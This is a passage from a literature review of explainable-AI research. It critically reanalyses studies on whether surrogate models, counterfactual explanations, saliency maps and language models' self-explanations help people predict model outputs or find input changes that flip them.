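| Mushrooms, threshold crossing (rules) | 69.4% | 49.0% |
| Mushrooms, inverse calculation (weights) | 69.5% | 48.9% |
| Mushrooms, inverse feature attribution (weights) | 71.4% | 44.9% |

For the wines, the tree's thresholds were so far from the network's that nearly half of the edits that changed the tree's output didn't change the network's. The weights were much less misleading. Threshold crossing did slightly better than either strategy for weights when scored against the explanation, but at least 14 points worse when scored against the network. People may therefore have done poorly with rules on the wines more because the tree's boundary was badly placed than because they found it hard to reason with a tree.

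In the simulation, edits with a wider margin also succeeded more often, whatever the strategy. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the explanations' boundaries differ substantially from the networks' boundaries, and that making a good edit often requires discounting the explanation's boundary.

The simulated scores give a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the tree's errors. Suppose, as the simulation implies, that people with rules repeated an earlier change on 43% of trials and crossed a threshold on the rest. With the tree on the screen, their edits would change the network's output on 28% of wine trials, close to the 26.8% that real participants achieved, and the tree's output on 48%. Scoring predictions against the tree would also raise forward scores, because people would no longer lose marks for following it when it was wrong. If they followed it equally often whether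 it was right or wrong, a score of 74.8% against the network means they agreed with the tree 81% of the time. The gap would shrink from 48 percentage points to 33, so the tree's errors would account for about a third of it.

Correcting the 81% for guessing gives 62%, compared with 48% or less for change finding. That leaves a gap of at least 14 points that neither guessing nor the tree's errors can explain. This estimate depends on the simulation, and little direct evidence supports the share of repeated changes used in it.

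Other research suggests that surrogates often misplace boundaries. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) applied LIME to a classifier for points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The classifier's boundary ran in different directions near three points in different parts of the plot, but LIME produced lines with similar slopes that followed the overall shape of the data. These lines agreed with the classifier less well close to the three points than over a wider area.

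LIME draws its samples from the whole range of inputs and gives more weight to those near the case it is explaining. Laugel and colleagues instead searched outwards from the case until the output changed, and fitted the surrogate to samples around that point. On a credit dataset, this raised the surrogate's agreement with the model near each case from 0.67 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Making LIME concentrate on closer samples raised it only to 0.70.

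Global surrogates, like those in the wine study, may be even worse. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) compares methods by how far an input has to move in the direction each one suggests before a neural network's output changes. A single global explanation was the worst guide to the nearest decision boundary, behind LIME and two other local methods.

A surrogate can also reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines language models that stand in for other language models, using two measures. Prediction fidelity is how closely the two models agree on outputs, and attribution fidelity is how closely they agree on how much removing each part of the input matters. A surrogate that scores well only on prediction fidelity could pass every test of forward prediction and still mislead people about what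 to change in the input.

One possible remedy is to train the surrogate on counterfactual explanations, which lie just across the model's boundary. But Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) point out in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that this can shift the surrogate's boundary if the training treats those examples like any others, so their method handles them separately.

None of this affects the alien, restaurant or worksheet experiments. Lage and colleagues marked answers against the rules shown on the screen, and the worksheets that Slack and colleagues used were the models themselves. In the restaurant study, the group that saw no explanation scored 21 points lower on change finding than on forward prediction.

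### When no single change will work

Suppose an applicant to the toy bank earns £10,000, owes £50,000 and has just started work, which gives a total of 20 − 150 + 0 − 62 = −192. Raising income to the slider's maximum of £100,000 brings the total to −12, clearing the debt brings it to −42, and raising time in the job to the maximum of 40 years brings it to −32. The bank still refuses the loan after any one of these changes. A person who may change only one attribute therefore can't get this applicant approved, however well they understand the model.

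Such cases are common in lending data. Cheon and colleagues trained three kinds of model on each of three consumer-finance datasets and checked every person the models refused. Depending on the dataset and the model, between 25% and 93% could have reversed the decision by changing one attribute. For a logistic regression on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the figure was 41%. Another 37% needed to change at least two, and 22% could not have got approval at all.

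These percentages probably understate how well people did on the wines that had a solution. Bin Rawshan and colleagues let participants move any slider in either direction, while Cheon and colleagues ruled out impossible changes, such as becoming younger. Even so, some wines may have had no solution, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues do not report how many. If a quarter had none, people with weights would have succeeded on 58% of the rest, and people with rules on 36%.

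The simulation gives some reason to suspect that the sliders' limits contribute to the gap. Its version of inverse calculation works out exactly how far to move an attribute, yet it changed the output of its own formula on only 57% of wine trials. Cases where the formula and the network already disagreed can explain only a small part of the shortfall. The chosen attribute probably often reached the end of its range before the output changed, although moving a different one might have worked.

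Moving an attribute further doesn't always help either. Cheon and colleagues describe a person who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they reduced this to 66%, reject them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. A single weight or threshold can't represent a boundary like this, and someone who went below 66% to be safe could end up rejected.

The one-attribute limit is a problem only for studies that ask people to find a change themselves. Every what-if question has an answer, and Waterschoot and colleagues asked people to pick a change from a list that contained a correct one.

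### What remains

On the wines, people given the weights may have been no worse at changing the output than at predicting it. Their corrected scores on the two tasks are within a point of each other if random edits never work, and the score for changing the output would be the higher one if enough of the wines had no solution. If random edits work 20% of the time, the scores are 15 points apart again, before any allowance for wines with no solution. Without knowing how often random edits work and how many wines had no solution, we can't tell from the study whether counterfactual reasoning was harder, or by how much. The evidence is somewhat better for people who could see the tree, but the remaining gap of 14 points or more depends on the simulation and could still reflect missing feedback or wines that no single change would flip.

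The gap in Lage and colleagues' experiments is much better supported. People could see the exact rules and received feedback on every type of question, yet they did worse on what-if questions than on verification questions, even though both had the same two possible answers. The gap in the restaurant study also holds up, though each person answered only two questions of each kind. In Slack and colleagues' study, the gap for the neural network was smaller, but neither chance nor a faulty explanation can account for it.

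These results support the claim that counterfactual questions are often harder, but not that they are inherently harder. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study did just as well on the what-if question as on forward prediction when the model was a decision tree.

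## Which explanations help people reason about changes?

Counterfactual explanations can help people change a model's output. The best evidence comes from a game in which beginners choose an input, see one that would have worked better, and try again. But players can do well by copying what they see, so the game doesn't show that they learn to find changes for themselves. There is no good evidence that counterfactual explanations improve forward prediction or what-if prediction, or that they work better than weights for either. Other explanations have had mixed results in helping people find changes. People did better with weights than with rules on the wines. Global word weights with a list of cues helped people mislead BERT, but LIME's weights didn't help them do so.

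### A game about feeding aliens

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game for studying counterfactual explanations and reports two experiments that use it. The game is unrelated to the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues. Players look after a pack of aliens and feed them a mixture of five plants, with up to six leaves of each. A decision tree predicts from the mixture how much the pack will grow or shrink. Players don't know which plants matter and can't work it out from what they know about real animals. They make 12 choices, and after every second choice they see a summary of the last two. Some players also see, for each of those two choices, a similar mixture that would have had a better result.

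Succeeding in this game is a form of change finding. A player whose pack is shrinking knows the input and the output, and has to find a different input that improves the output. This is easier in some respects than flipping a wine's label, because the output, a growth rate, can improve gradually and players learn after every choice whether their change worked.

Both experiments compared players who saw counterfactual explanations with players who saw only the summary. In the first, plant 2 made the pack grow only if the player also gave one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. About one in eight of the 16,807 possible mixtures meets both conditions, so someone who varies the amount of plant 2 will usually see no effect. None of the 19 players without explanations had raised their pack above the minimum of two aliens by the last round. The 20 players with explanations had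 significantly larger packs from the ninth round onwards.

The second experiment dropped the condition on plant 5. Some of the 21 players without explanations now increased their packs, but the 22 players with explanations were significantly ahead from the fifth round on.

### Learning or copying?

In this game, a counterfactual explanation is a better mixture of plants, and the player chooses a mixture on the next screen. A player can therefore improve by copying each suggestion, without working out which plant is responsible.

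After the game, players said which plants they thought were relevant and, in a separate question, which were irrelevant. Each question covered five plants, so guessing would give 2.5 correct answers on average. Players also rated how helpful the feedback was, from 1 to 5.

| Plants that mattered | Feedback | Relevant plants: correct answers | Irrelevant plants: correct answers | Rated helpfulness |
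|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Summary only | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Three | Summary and counterfactuals | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Two | Summary only | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Two | Summary and counterfactuals | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.7 |

When three plants mattered, the explanations improved players' knowledge as well as their packs, but when two mattered, they improved only the packs. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* warns that its knowledge questions may be too crude to detect differences, and notes that all the players with explanations recognised the importance of plant 2, compared with 57% of the others. But if everyone with explanations was right about plant 2, their average of 3.2 correct answers leaves only 2.2 for the other four plants, and guessing would give 2. Their packs could hardly have grown unless they often met the condition on plant 4, yet they seem to have learned only the main ingredient, plant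 2, as would happen if they copied the explanations.

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* contrasts its results with an earlier study by Lim and colleagues, in which what-if explanations gave people no advantage when they manipulated inputs called A, B and C. Lim and colleagues showed people a series of explanations and tested them afterwards, while Alien Zoo alternates between choices and feedback. The paper suggests that people learn more when they take an active part. That may be right, but people also can't copy from the explanations during a separate test, which could equally explain why the benefit disappeared. A study could help decide between these accounts by letting people play with explanations for a while and then giving them new starting mixtures without explanations.

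### Close suggestions and plausible ones

To generate an explanation, Kuhl and colleagues used the method that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, which searches for the input x′ that minimises

ℓ(h(x′), y′) + C · θ(x′, x).

Here h is the model, x is the player's mixture, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalizes missing the desired output. θ measures how far the suggestion is from the player's mixture, and C sets how much that distance counts. The result is a *closest* counterfactual.

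Such a suggestion may not resemble anything in the model's training data. For a loan applicant, it might combine a doctorate with an age of 17. Some researchers therefore add a *plausibility* constraint, and Kuhl and colleagues tested a version that allowed only mixtures from the training data. They expected players to learn more from these plausible suggestions.

Instead, among the 74 players in the analysis, the 40 who received closest counterfactuals had larger packs in the last two rounds than the 34 who received plausible ones. Only the difference in the final round would remain statistically significant after correcting for comparisons across 12 rounds. The difference in round 11 had an uncorrected p-value of 0.012.

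Closest counterfactuals may have worked better because they change less. If a player gives two leaves of plant 2 and one leaf of everything else, the closest counterfactual might add only a third leaf of plant 2, which shows the player that plant 2 matters. If that mixture is missing from the training data, the plausible counterfactual has to be a different mixture. It may also change plants that have no effect, and then the player can't tell which change improved the result.

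A small change is also easier to copy. The choice screen reset every plant to zero and showed the player's previous mixture, but not the suggestion. A player could reproduce a closest counterfactual by remembering one difference from the mixture on the screen, while a plausible one could require remembering several. This fits the survey, where the two groups showed similar knowledge of the plants. The closest group had larger packs, but it scored 2.9 out of 5 on questions about relevant plants, which was not reliably better than guessing.

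Kuhl and colleagues offer other explanations. A near miss may motivate people to try harder, and players who don't know what these aliens normally eat can't recognize a suggestion from the training data as more plausible. Loan applicants know which combinations of age, education and income are realistic, so closest counterfactuals may not have the same advantage for them.

In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) report a pilot with 20 crowd-workers. The explanation people preferred matched the one a distance formula rated closest in only 64% of cases. The formula treats a change as small if the numbers move little, but a person may care more about the effort the change takes. The study measured people's preferences and did not test what they learned from the explanations.

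### What would have been better, and what would have been worse

A counterfactual explanation can also describe a change that would have made the result worse. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) compared this kind of explanation with the kind that describes an improvement, using the version of Alien Zoo in which two plants matter. They analysed data from 158 Prolific players in four groups of about 40. After every second round, one group saw two better mixtures, another saw two worse ones, a third saw one of each, and the fourth saw only the summary.

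Players who saw better mixtures did best. They were ahead of players without explanations from round 4, those who saw worse mixtures from round 7, and the mixed group from round 8. The mixed group was ahead of the players without explanations in the last five rounds. Seeing only worse mixtures had no detectable benefit over seeing no explanation.

Kuhl and colleagues attribute this to *regulatory fit*, the idea that people do better when information matches their goals. Players wanted to improve, so advice on how to improve suited them, while learning that things could have been worse may have made them complacent. But the groups also ranked in order of how many mixtures players could copy from each feedback screen, which was two in the best group, one in the mixed group and none in the others.

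Seeing a worse mixture helps only someone who can infer a better one from it. This is simple with the toy bank's formula, because if a lower income reduces the total, a higher one raises it. The same inference can fail in the game, because plant 2 helps only up to five leaves, and only with one or two leaves of plant 4. Moving away from a bad amount therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a good one.

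The survey again showed smaller differences than the game. Out of ten judgements about which plants mattered, players who saw better mixtures averaged 6.6 correct, the mixed group 6.0 and players who saw worse mixtures 5.2, where guessing would give 5. The group without explanations scored highest, with 6.7, but many of its members answered that they didn't know, and Kuhl and colleagues excluded those answers. Players also rated how clear and usable the feedback was, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average ratings were 0.76 for better mixtures, 0.75 for mixed, 0.71 for worse and 0.76 for no explanations. These differences were not significant, although the two groups at 0.76 had played very differently.

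An experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023) suggests that comparing a case with a worse one may help people with another task, deciding how to act in new cases. As Kuhl and colleagues describe it, participants saw an app's inputs and decisions with either a counterfactual explanation or a causal one, which attributes the decision to some feature of the case. The app judged either whether someone's blood alcohol was over the driving limit, a familiar subject, or whether a chemical was safe, an unfamiliar one. Participants then looked at new cases without the app's decisions and said whether they would be prepared to drive or to handle the chemical. Their choices agreed with the app's decisions more often when the earlier explanations had compared a case with a worse one.

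Kuhl and colleagues call this an incidental finding, since Celar and Byrne were investigating familiarity. It doesn't contradict the game results, because the tasks differ. Seeing a safe case beside an unsafe one shows people when driving becomes unsafe, which is what they need to know to decide whether to drive. The player, however, is trying to enlarge a pack and needs to know which changes would do that.

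### Do counterfactual explanations help people predict?

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of prediction in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They recruited 236 people through Mechanical Turk and gave them a model that estimated the value of Dutch houses from ten attributes, such as living area and year of construction. One group saw no explanation. Another saw weights from SHAP, a local method that divides a prediction among the attributes. A third saw a *point* counterfactual, a single altered house that the model would value at €50,000 less. The last saw an *interval* counterfactual, which gives a range for each attribute.

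In the toy bank example, a point counterfactual for the original applicant might be an income of £42,000 with everything else unchanged. An interval counterfactual might be an income between £42,000 and £46,000 together with a debt between £6,000 and £10,000. Every combination within those ranges leads to approval, so the applicant learns about a region beyond the decision boundary instead of one point.

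For the first 20 houses, participants saw the model's estimate and any explanation they were given, then guessed the true price. For the next 20, they saw only the house, and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate before receiving feedback. None of the explanations significantly affected how well participants guessed the model's estimate, a task called forward prediction.

Röber and colleagues do report that intervals helped on the first 20 houses. Errors were lower than in the group with no explanation by 0.16 standard deviations with intervals, 0.12 with points and 0.10 with weights, but only the reduction with intervals was significant. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant, so the paper's figures don't support its conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. The p-value for point counterfactuals implies a standard error of about 0.07,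 which is larger than the 0.04 difference between points and intervals.

Guessing a house's true price also doesn't test whether someone understands the model, because people could reduce their errors by staying close to the model's estimate, which they could see. The last part of the experiment suggests that some did. When participants could either give their own estimate or use the model's, those who had seen intervals chose the model's more often than those who had seen no explanation. The intervals may have increased people's trust in the model without improving their knowledge of it.

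Other experiments cast doubt on whether counterfactual explanations generally improve prediction. *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Dai and colleagues (2022) in which people did prediction and diagnosis tasks about farming and an abstract subject. Some participants saw counterfactual explanations, some saw explanations of what would happen if a value changed in future, and others saw plain descriptions. The three groups performed similarly and gave similar ratings of helpfulness.

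The kind of attribute may matter more than the kind of explanation. Kuhl and colleagues cite work by Warren and colleagues in which people understood explanations more readily when they concerned categories than when they concerned continuous quantities. This would make sense for counterfactual reasoning, because people must consider how far to change a quantity, whereas switching a category either changes the output or doesn't. The evidence on whether counterfactual explanations help at all seems mixed, since Röber and colleagues cite Warren and colleagues' 2022 paper both for a measured improvement in understanding and for the lack of one.

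Some explanations show changes that make no difference to the output. Mertes et al. (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, alter only attributes that the model ignores, so people can see what is irrelevant. If the toy bank's form asked for a star sign, an alterfactual explanation would show the same applicant with a different sign and the same refusal. In their user study, these explanations improved people's understanding of the model and taught them different things than counterfactual explanations did. Alterfactual explanations could help with what-if questions, where people have to recognise changes that don't flip the output. But a reader has to know that the attribute never matters, because raising the applicant's income to £36,000 also leaves the refusal in place, even though income matters a great deal.

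### Letting people steer the explanations

If one counterfactual explanation is too narrow, people might learn more by asking for others. Suffian and colleagues tested this with a version of the alien game where each mixture is either healthy or unhealthy. Players set a range for each plant and could press a Help button for a suggestion within those ranges. Two methods supplied the suggestions. UFCE searches for the nearest healthy mixture that changes one, two or three plants, while DiCE is also designed to make its suggestions differ from one another. A control group had no Help button.

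Of the 101 participants, 70 completed the experiment successfully, including 24 in the control group. Suffian and colleagues report that UFCE improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust, and that players relied on its suggestions more than on DiCE's. Both methods let players set the ranges, so that control can't explain UFCE's advantage over DiCE. The suggestions were again ready-made solutions, so players may have performed better partly because they copied them.

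Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested control more directly in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, and asked questions that people couldn't answer by copying. In a laboratory, 64 students of technical subjects in Karlsruhe had half an hour to explore a model with five inputs, A to E, and one yes-or-no output. Only three of the inputs affected the output. The other two were related to each other.

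Students could choose any of ten cases and request ten counterfactuals at a time. One group used sliders to make the program more or less likely to change a particular input, or to prevent it from changing that input. For the second group, the program set the sliders at random for each request. The third group had fixed settings. All three groups could see as many counterfactuals as they wanted, so any benefit of the sliders should come from controlling the search and not from having more information.

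The test afterwards had one question about which inputs mattered, three forward predictions on new cases, and two change-finding questions with three options each. The groups did not differ significantly in their combined score. Students with fixed settings rated their understanding highest, while those who controlled the sliders reported the most mental effort and frustration. Kölmel and colleagues had predicted that random settings would work best, because beginners might not know what to try but could still benefit from variety. Students in that group explored each case more deeply and for longer, but they did not score significantly higher.

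Every group received counterfactual explanations, so these results concern the effect of control over the explanations, not whether the explanations help. The combined score also mixes forward prediction with change finding, so it could stay the same if an arrangement helped with one and hindered the other.

People may benefit from seeing several counterfactuals even if choosing them doesn't help. Kölmel and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023), in which exploring several counterfactuals improved both measured and self-rated understanding compared with seeing one. This result gives some support to Wachter and colleagues' view on showing several changes.

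### Highlighted images for people who know machine learning

Most of these participants were beginners, and developers might get more out of explanations. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave 42 people with some experience of machine learning two tasks about networks that detect buses and trains in photographs. In the model-selection task, people had to say which of two networks was more likely to be right about an image. One of the networks had learned from mislabelled data and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the what-if task, people saw a photograph, the network's output for it, and a copy of the photograph with a large blurred rectangle, and had to say whether the output would change for the copy.

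The explanations were *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network. SmoothGrad and GradCAM are two common methods for making them. Im and colleagues also designed an "oracle" map by hand to make the answers as easy as possible to find. In the what-if task, it highlighted the vehicle if the network had detected one, and random specks if it hadn't. Each person saw one kind of map, either with the 32 training examples only or throughout.

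| Saliency map | Model selection correct | What-if prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| GradCAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No saliency map made a significant difference to either task. The result closest to significance was a harmful effect of SmoothGrad on model selection. Even the oracle map didn't reliably help people, although its highlighting always indicated the right answer for model selection, so anyone who worked out how to read it could have scored 100% on that task.

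In the what-if task, blurring part of a photograph never changed the network's output if the network hadn't detected a bus or train in the original. Half the photographs contained no bus or train, so someone who knew this pattern and guessed on the rest would have scored about 75%, as long as the network was usually right. When Im and colleagues asked participants to describe how the model worked, five of the six people without maps mentioned the pattern, compared with three of the 24 who had SmoothGrad or GradCAM. A difference that large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand times. The maps seem to have drawn people's attention to details of individual images and away from a simple fact about the model.

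Noticing the pattern wasn't enough to apply it, however. The people without maps still scored only 57%.

### What small studies could have missed

Im and colleagues acknowledge that, with about six people in each condition, they could have missed a substantial benefit. Six people answering 12 what-if questions each give 72 answers. Even if those answers were independent, an explanation would have needed to raise accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points to have an 80% chance of reaching the study's threshold for significance. Answers from the same person are rarely independent, so the true figure is probably higher. The oracle's 11-point advantage on the what-if task could be real or due to chance.

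The Karlsruhe study had about 21 students per group. Two groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is larger than most teaching methods achieve. The study therefore rules out a dramatic benefit from controlling the sliders, but the benefit could still be large enough to be useful.

The lack of improvement in forward prediction in the house-price study is more informative. If the second part of that study was about as precise as the first, it would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so any benefit from counterfactual explanations was probably small. They may still help people predict the outputs of other models.

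Self-ratings raise the same problem. In the comparison of closest and plausible counterfactuals, the group shown the closest counterfactuals rated the feedback 0.17 points more usable on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. There was a detectable difference between the groups in the game but not in the ratings, though their opinions could still have differed by more than half a point.

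Even a large study can't show whether explanations help people reason about changes unless it has a suitable control group. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes an experiment with MC-BRP, a method that gives ranges of attribute values for which a prediction would be reasonable. People who saw the explanations made two forward predictions and answered one counterfactual question. The control group didn't answer these questions, because they were impossible to answer without the explanations. Röber and colleagues put accuracy in such a study at around 81%, but without a comparison, that figure doesn't show that the explanations helped.

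Researchers can avoid wasting small samples by testing explanations on a computer first. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train an algorithm on the information that participants would see and check whether it can answer the study's questions. They report that this identifies which explanations will help people with forward prediction and counterfactual reasoning. Im and colleagues object that the counterfactual task had only two variables, which makes it hard to know whether the findings apply to realistic problems. Simulations can also miss differences in how people interpret an explanation. An algorithm could easily learn the highlighting rules of Im and colleagues' own oracle map, but participants interpreted the map in widely different ways.

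## Do language models' explanations of themselves help people predict them?

Language models' explanations of themselves may help people predict them a little, but the evidence from people is weak. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict the answers of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, while confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy seems larger when other language models make the predictions instead of people, partly because of how researchers score them. These studies test what-if prediction without a matching forward-prediction task, so they can't show which is harder.

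### Moving the test to a related question

A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences. Like LIME's display, this text often reveals the answer, so Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, ask whether a reader can use it to infer the model's answer to a different question. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't fly, its answer is correct, but its explanation has misled the reader.

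GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when researchers asked, it said no. The explanation was factually correct and logically sound, but it would lead a reader to predict the model's next answer incorrectly.

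Chen and colleagues measure two properties of an explanation. A language model writes several follow-up questions, and the reader uses the explanation to infer the explained model's answers where possible. *Precision*, one of the two properties, is the share of those inferences that match the explained model's actual answers. If a reader can infer answers to six of ten follow-ups, and the explained model gives the expected answer to five of the six, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

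*Generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of follow-ups that the reader could answer. If three follow-ups have pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and generality is 0.6. An explanation about people who don't eat meat applies to more varied questions than one about Muslims who don't eat pork. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two measures, so an explanation that applies to varied questions may still lead to wrong predictions about them.

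### Judging only what follows from the explanation

When people tried this task, they disagreed about what they could infer. In one example, a model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some readers thought they could infer the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought they couldn't, because the explanation didn't mention turtles or sharks.

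To reduce such disagreements, Chen and colleagues asked readers to judge entailment, meaning whether the explanation implied an answer to the follow-up question. Readers had to accept the model's claims even when they were false. If a model had claimed that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers were to infer that it would say pigs can too. If a relevant explanation left out a fact, readers could look it up and were to assume that the model knew it. If the explanation implied nothing about the follow-up, readers marked it as unhelpful, and the question did not count towards precision.

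This makes the score a better measure of the explanation but a worse one of how hard people find what-if prediction. The language model that wrote the follow-up questions was instructed to choose ones whose answers it could confidently guess. Readers, who had all passed an exam on the task, then set aside about 41% of the follow-ups to factual questions. Much of what makes other what-if questions difficult, such as not knowing whether a change matters, leads here to an "unhelpful" mark rather than a wrong answer.

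Even with these rules, agreement was limited. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.50 between people on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. It was only 0.27 on a task where the model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. GPT-4's agreement with people was similar, at 0.49 and 0.30. Chen and colleagues therefore used human readers for StrategyQA and GPT-4 for the replies.

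With human readers, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. Precision did not clearly differ between step-by-step reasoning before the answer (*chain of thought*) and justification after it. It did depend on the explanation's content, falling from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen.

These scores don't show that the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. The models answered 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly. If the follow-ups were about as difficult, someone who ignored the explanations and looked up the true answers would have matched the models' answers almost as often as the readers did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to some of the follow-ups. One explanation gives the weights of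 a hummingbird and a pea, and the follow-up asks whether a pea would balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the reader also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, so the question mainly tests the model's general knowledge.

Raters judged how well each explanation justified its answer, but their judgements had a correlation of only 0.01 with precision. Different raters' judgements had a correlation of 0.39 with one another, so noise in the ratings can't explain the result. Hase and Bansal also found no clear link between ratings and accuracy.

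### People with and without the explanations

Hong and Roth added the missing comparison by adopting Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design. Their experiment tests what-if prediction, because each prediction concerns a changed question, although they call it forward simulation. Their volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often and knew little about explainable AI. In the first round, the students saw a StrategyQA question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In the second round, they saw the same material plus GPT-4's explanation. They had to choose yes or no every time, even if they were guessing.

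The study used 50 original questions with seven kinds of follow-up. Language models wrote three kinds freely, and each of the other four edited the original question in a specific way. One changed an assumption, so a question about replacing bowling pins with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars might become one about Oscars modified to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. Another changed a quantity, for example by turning "all birds" into "some birds". The other two replaced a key term or added background facts. The table gives the share of correct predictions, based on 100 questions of each kind.

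| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improve people's predictions is stronger than these figures support. Predictions didn't improve on two of the seven kinds of follow-up, and they don't report a significance test. If the two rounds were independent samples of 700 answers, the margin of error on the two-point gain would be about five points either way. The real margin could be narrower because people answered the same questions twice, or wider because each person gave many answers.

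The scores are also low for a task where random guessing would score 50%. Across the full set of questions, the model gave the same answer to the follow-up as to the original about 54% of the time. If the 50 questions in the study were typical of the full set, a participant who always predicted no change would have scored only seven points below the average. On questions that changed an assumption, people did worse than guessing even with the explanations.

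Confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, a much larger change than in accuracy. No group repeated the task without explanations, so some of the increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time. If the explanations caused most of it, they made people more confident in predictions that were hardly more accurate.

Participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it gave a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up, such as a school-lunch programme covering only eligible students. It helped less when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention. GPT-4's explanation for the Oscars mostly described how they differ from bowling pins in purpose, shape and weight, which leaves it unclear what the model would answer if the shape and weight were the same. Some explanations led people away from a correct first guess. One participant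 took a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs to mean that the model would answer that police work is dangerous.

### Language models in the reader's place

Testing people is slow and expensive, so most studies of this kind give the task to another language model, called a *judge*. If a judge predicts better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains information that some reader can use. But people might not notice that information or might need a lot of effort to apply it, and they might also benefit from an explanation that doesn't help a judge.

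Hong and Roth also gave their task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the score of the weaker model, GPT-3.5, by about 30 percentage points and that of the stronger model, GPT-4.1, by about 15. These gains are not comparable with the two-point gain for people, because the models could decline to guess and the scoring counted each refusal as an error.

With GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, the stronger judge attempted 81% of the questions, up from 64% without them. Its score, averaged over the seven kinds of follow-up, rose from 54% to 70%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 86%. If it had tossed a coin on the questions it declined, as people in effect had to, it would have scored 72% without explanations and 79% with them. The gain would then be seven points instead of 16, which is still more than people achieved, although the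 judge answered a larger set of questions.

The judges were also poor substitutes for individual people. Hong and Roth report that judge and human gave the same yes-or-no prediction 60% of the time before explanations and 59% after. Those figures match their results for the weaker judge; the stronger judge averaged 57% in both rounds. Random guesses would agree half the time. Chen and colleagues found much better agreement between GPT-4 and people, but both were following strict rules about entailment and could mark a question as unanswerable. A judge may therefore be able to replace people in deciding what an explanation implies, but not in guessing the model's answer when the explanation implies little.

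*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares different kinds of explanation using GPT-5-mini as a judge. Three small language models answered questions about 1,204 passages, and the judge predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Some explanations were *verbalised attributions*, which a program produces by testing altered copies of the passage, as LIME does, and inserting the most influential sentences or words into a fixed template. Others were the model's own step-by-step reasoning or its justification after answering. The table shows how many percentage points each kind added to the judge's rate of exactly correct predictions.

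| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

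Rewording the evidence more fluently didn't make it more useful, and step-by-step reasoning was far more useful than a justification given after the answer. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Hong and Roth had found a clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning on StrategyQA. The difference may come from the passages, because reasoning about a passage can mention facts that also answer the second question.

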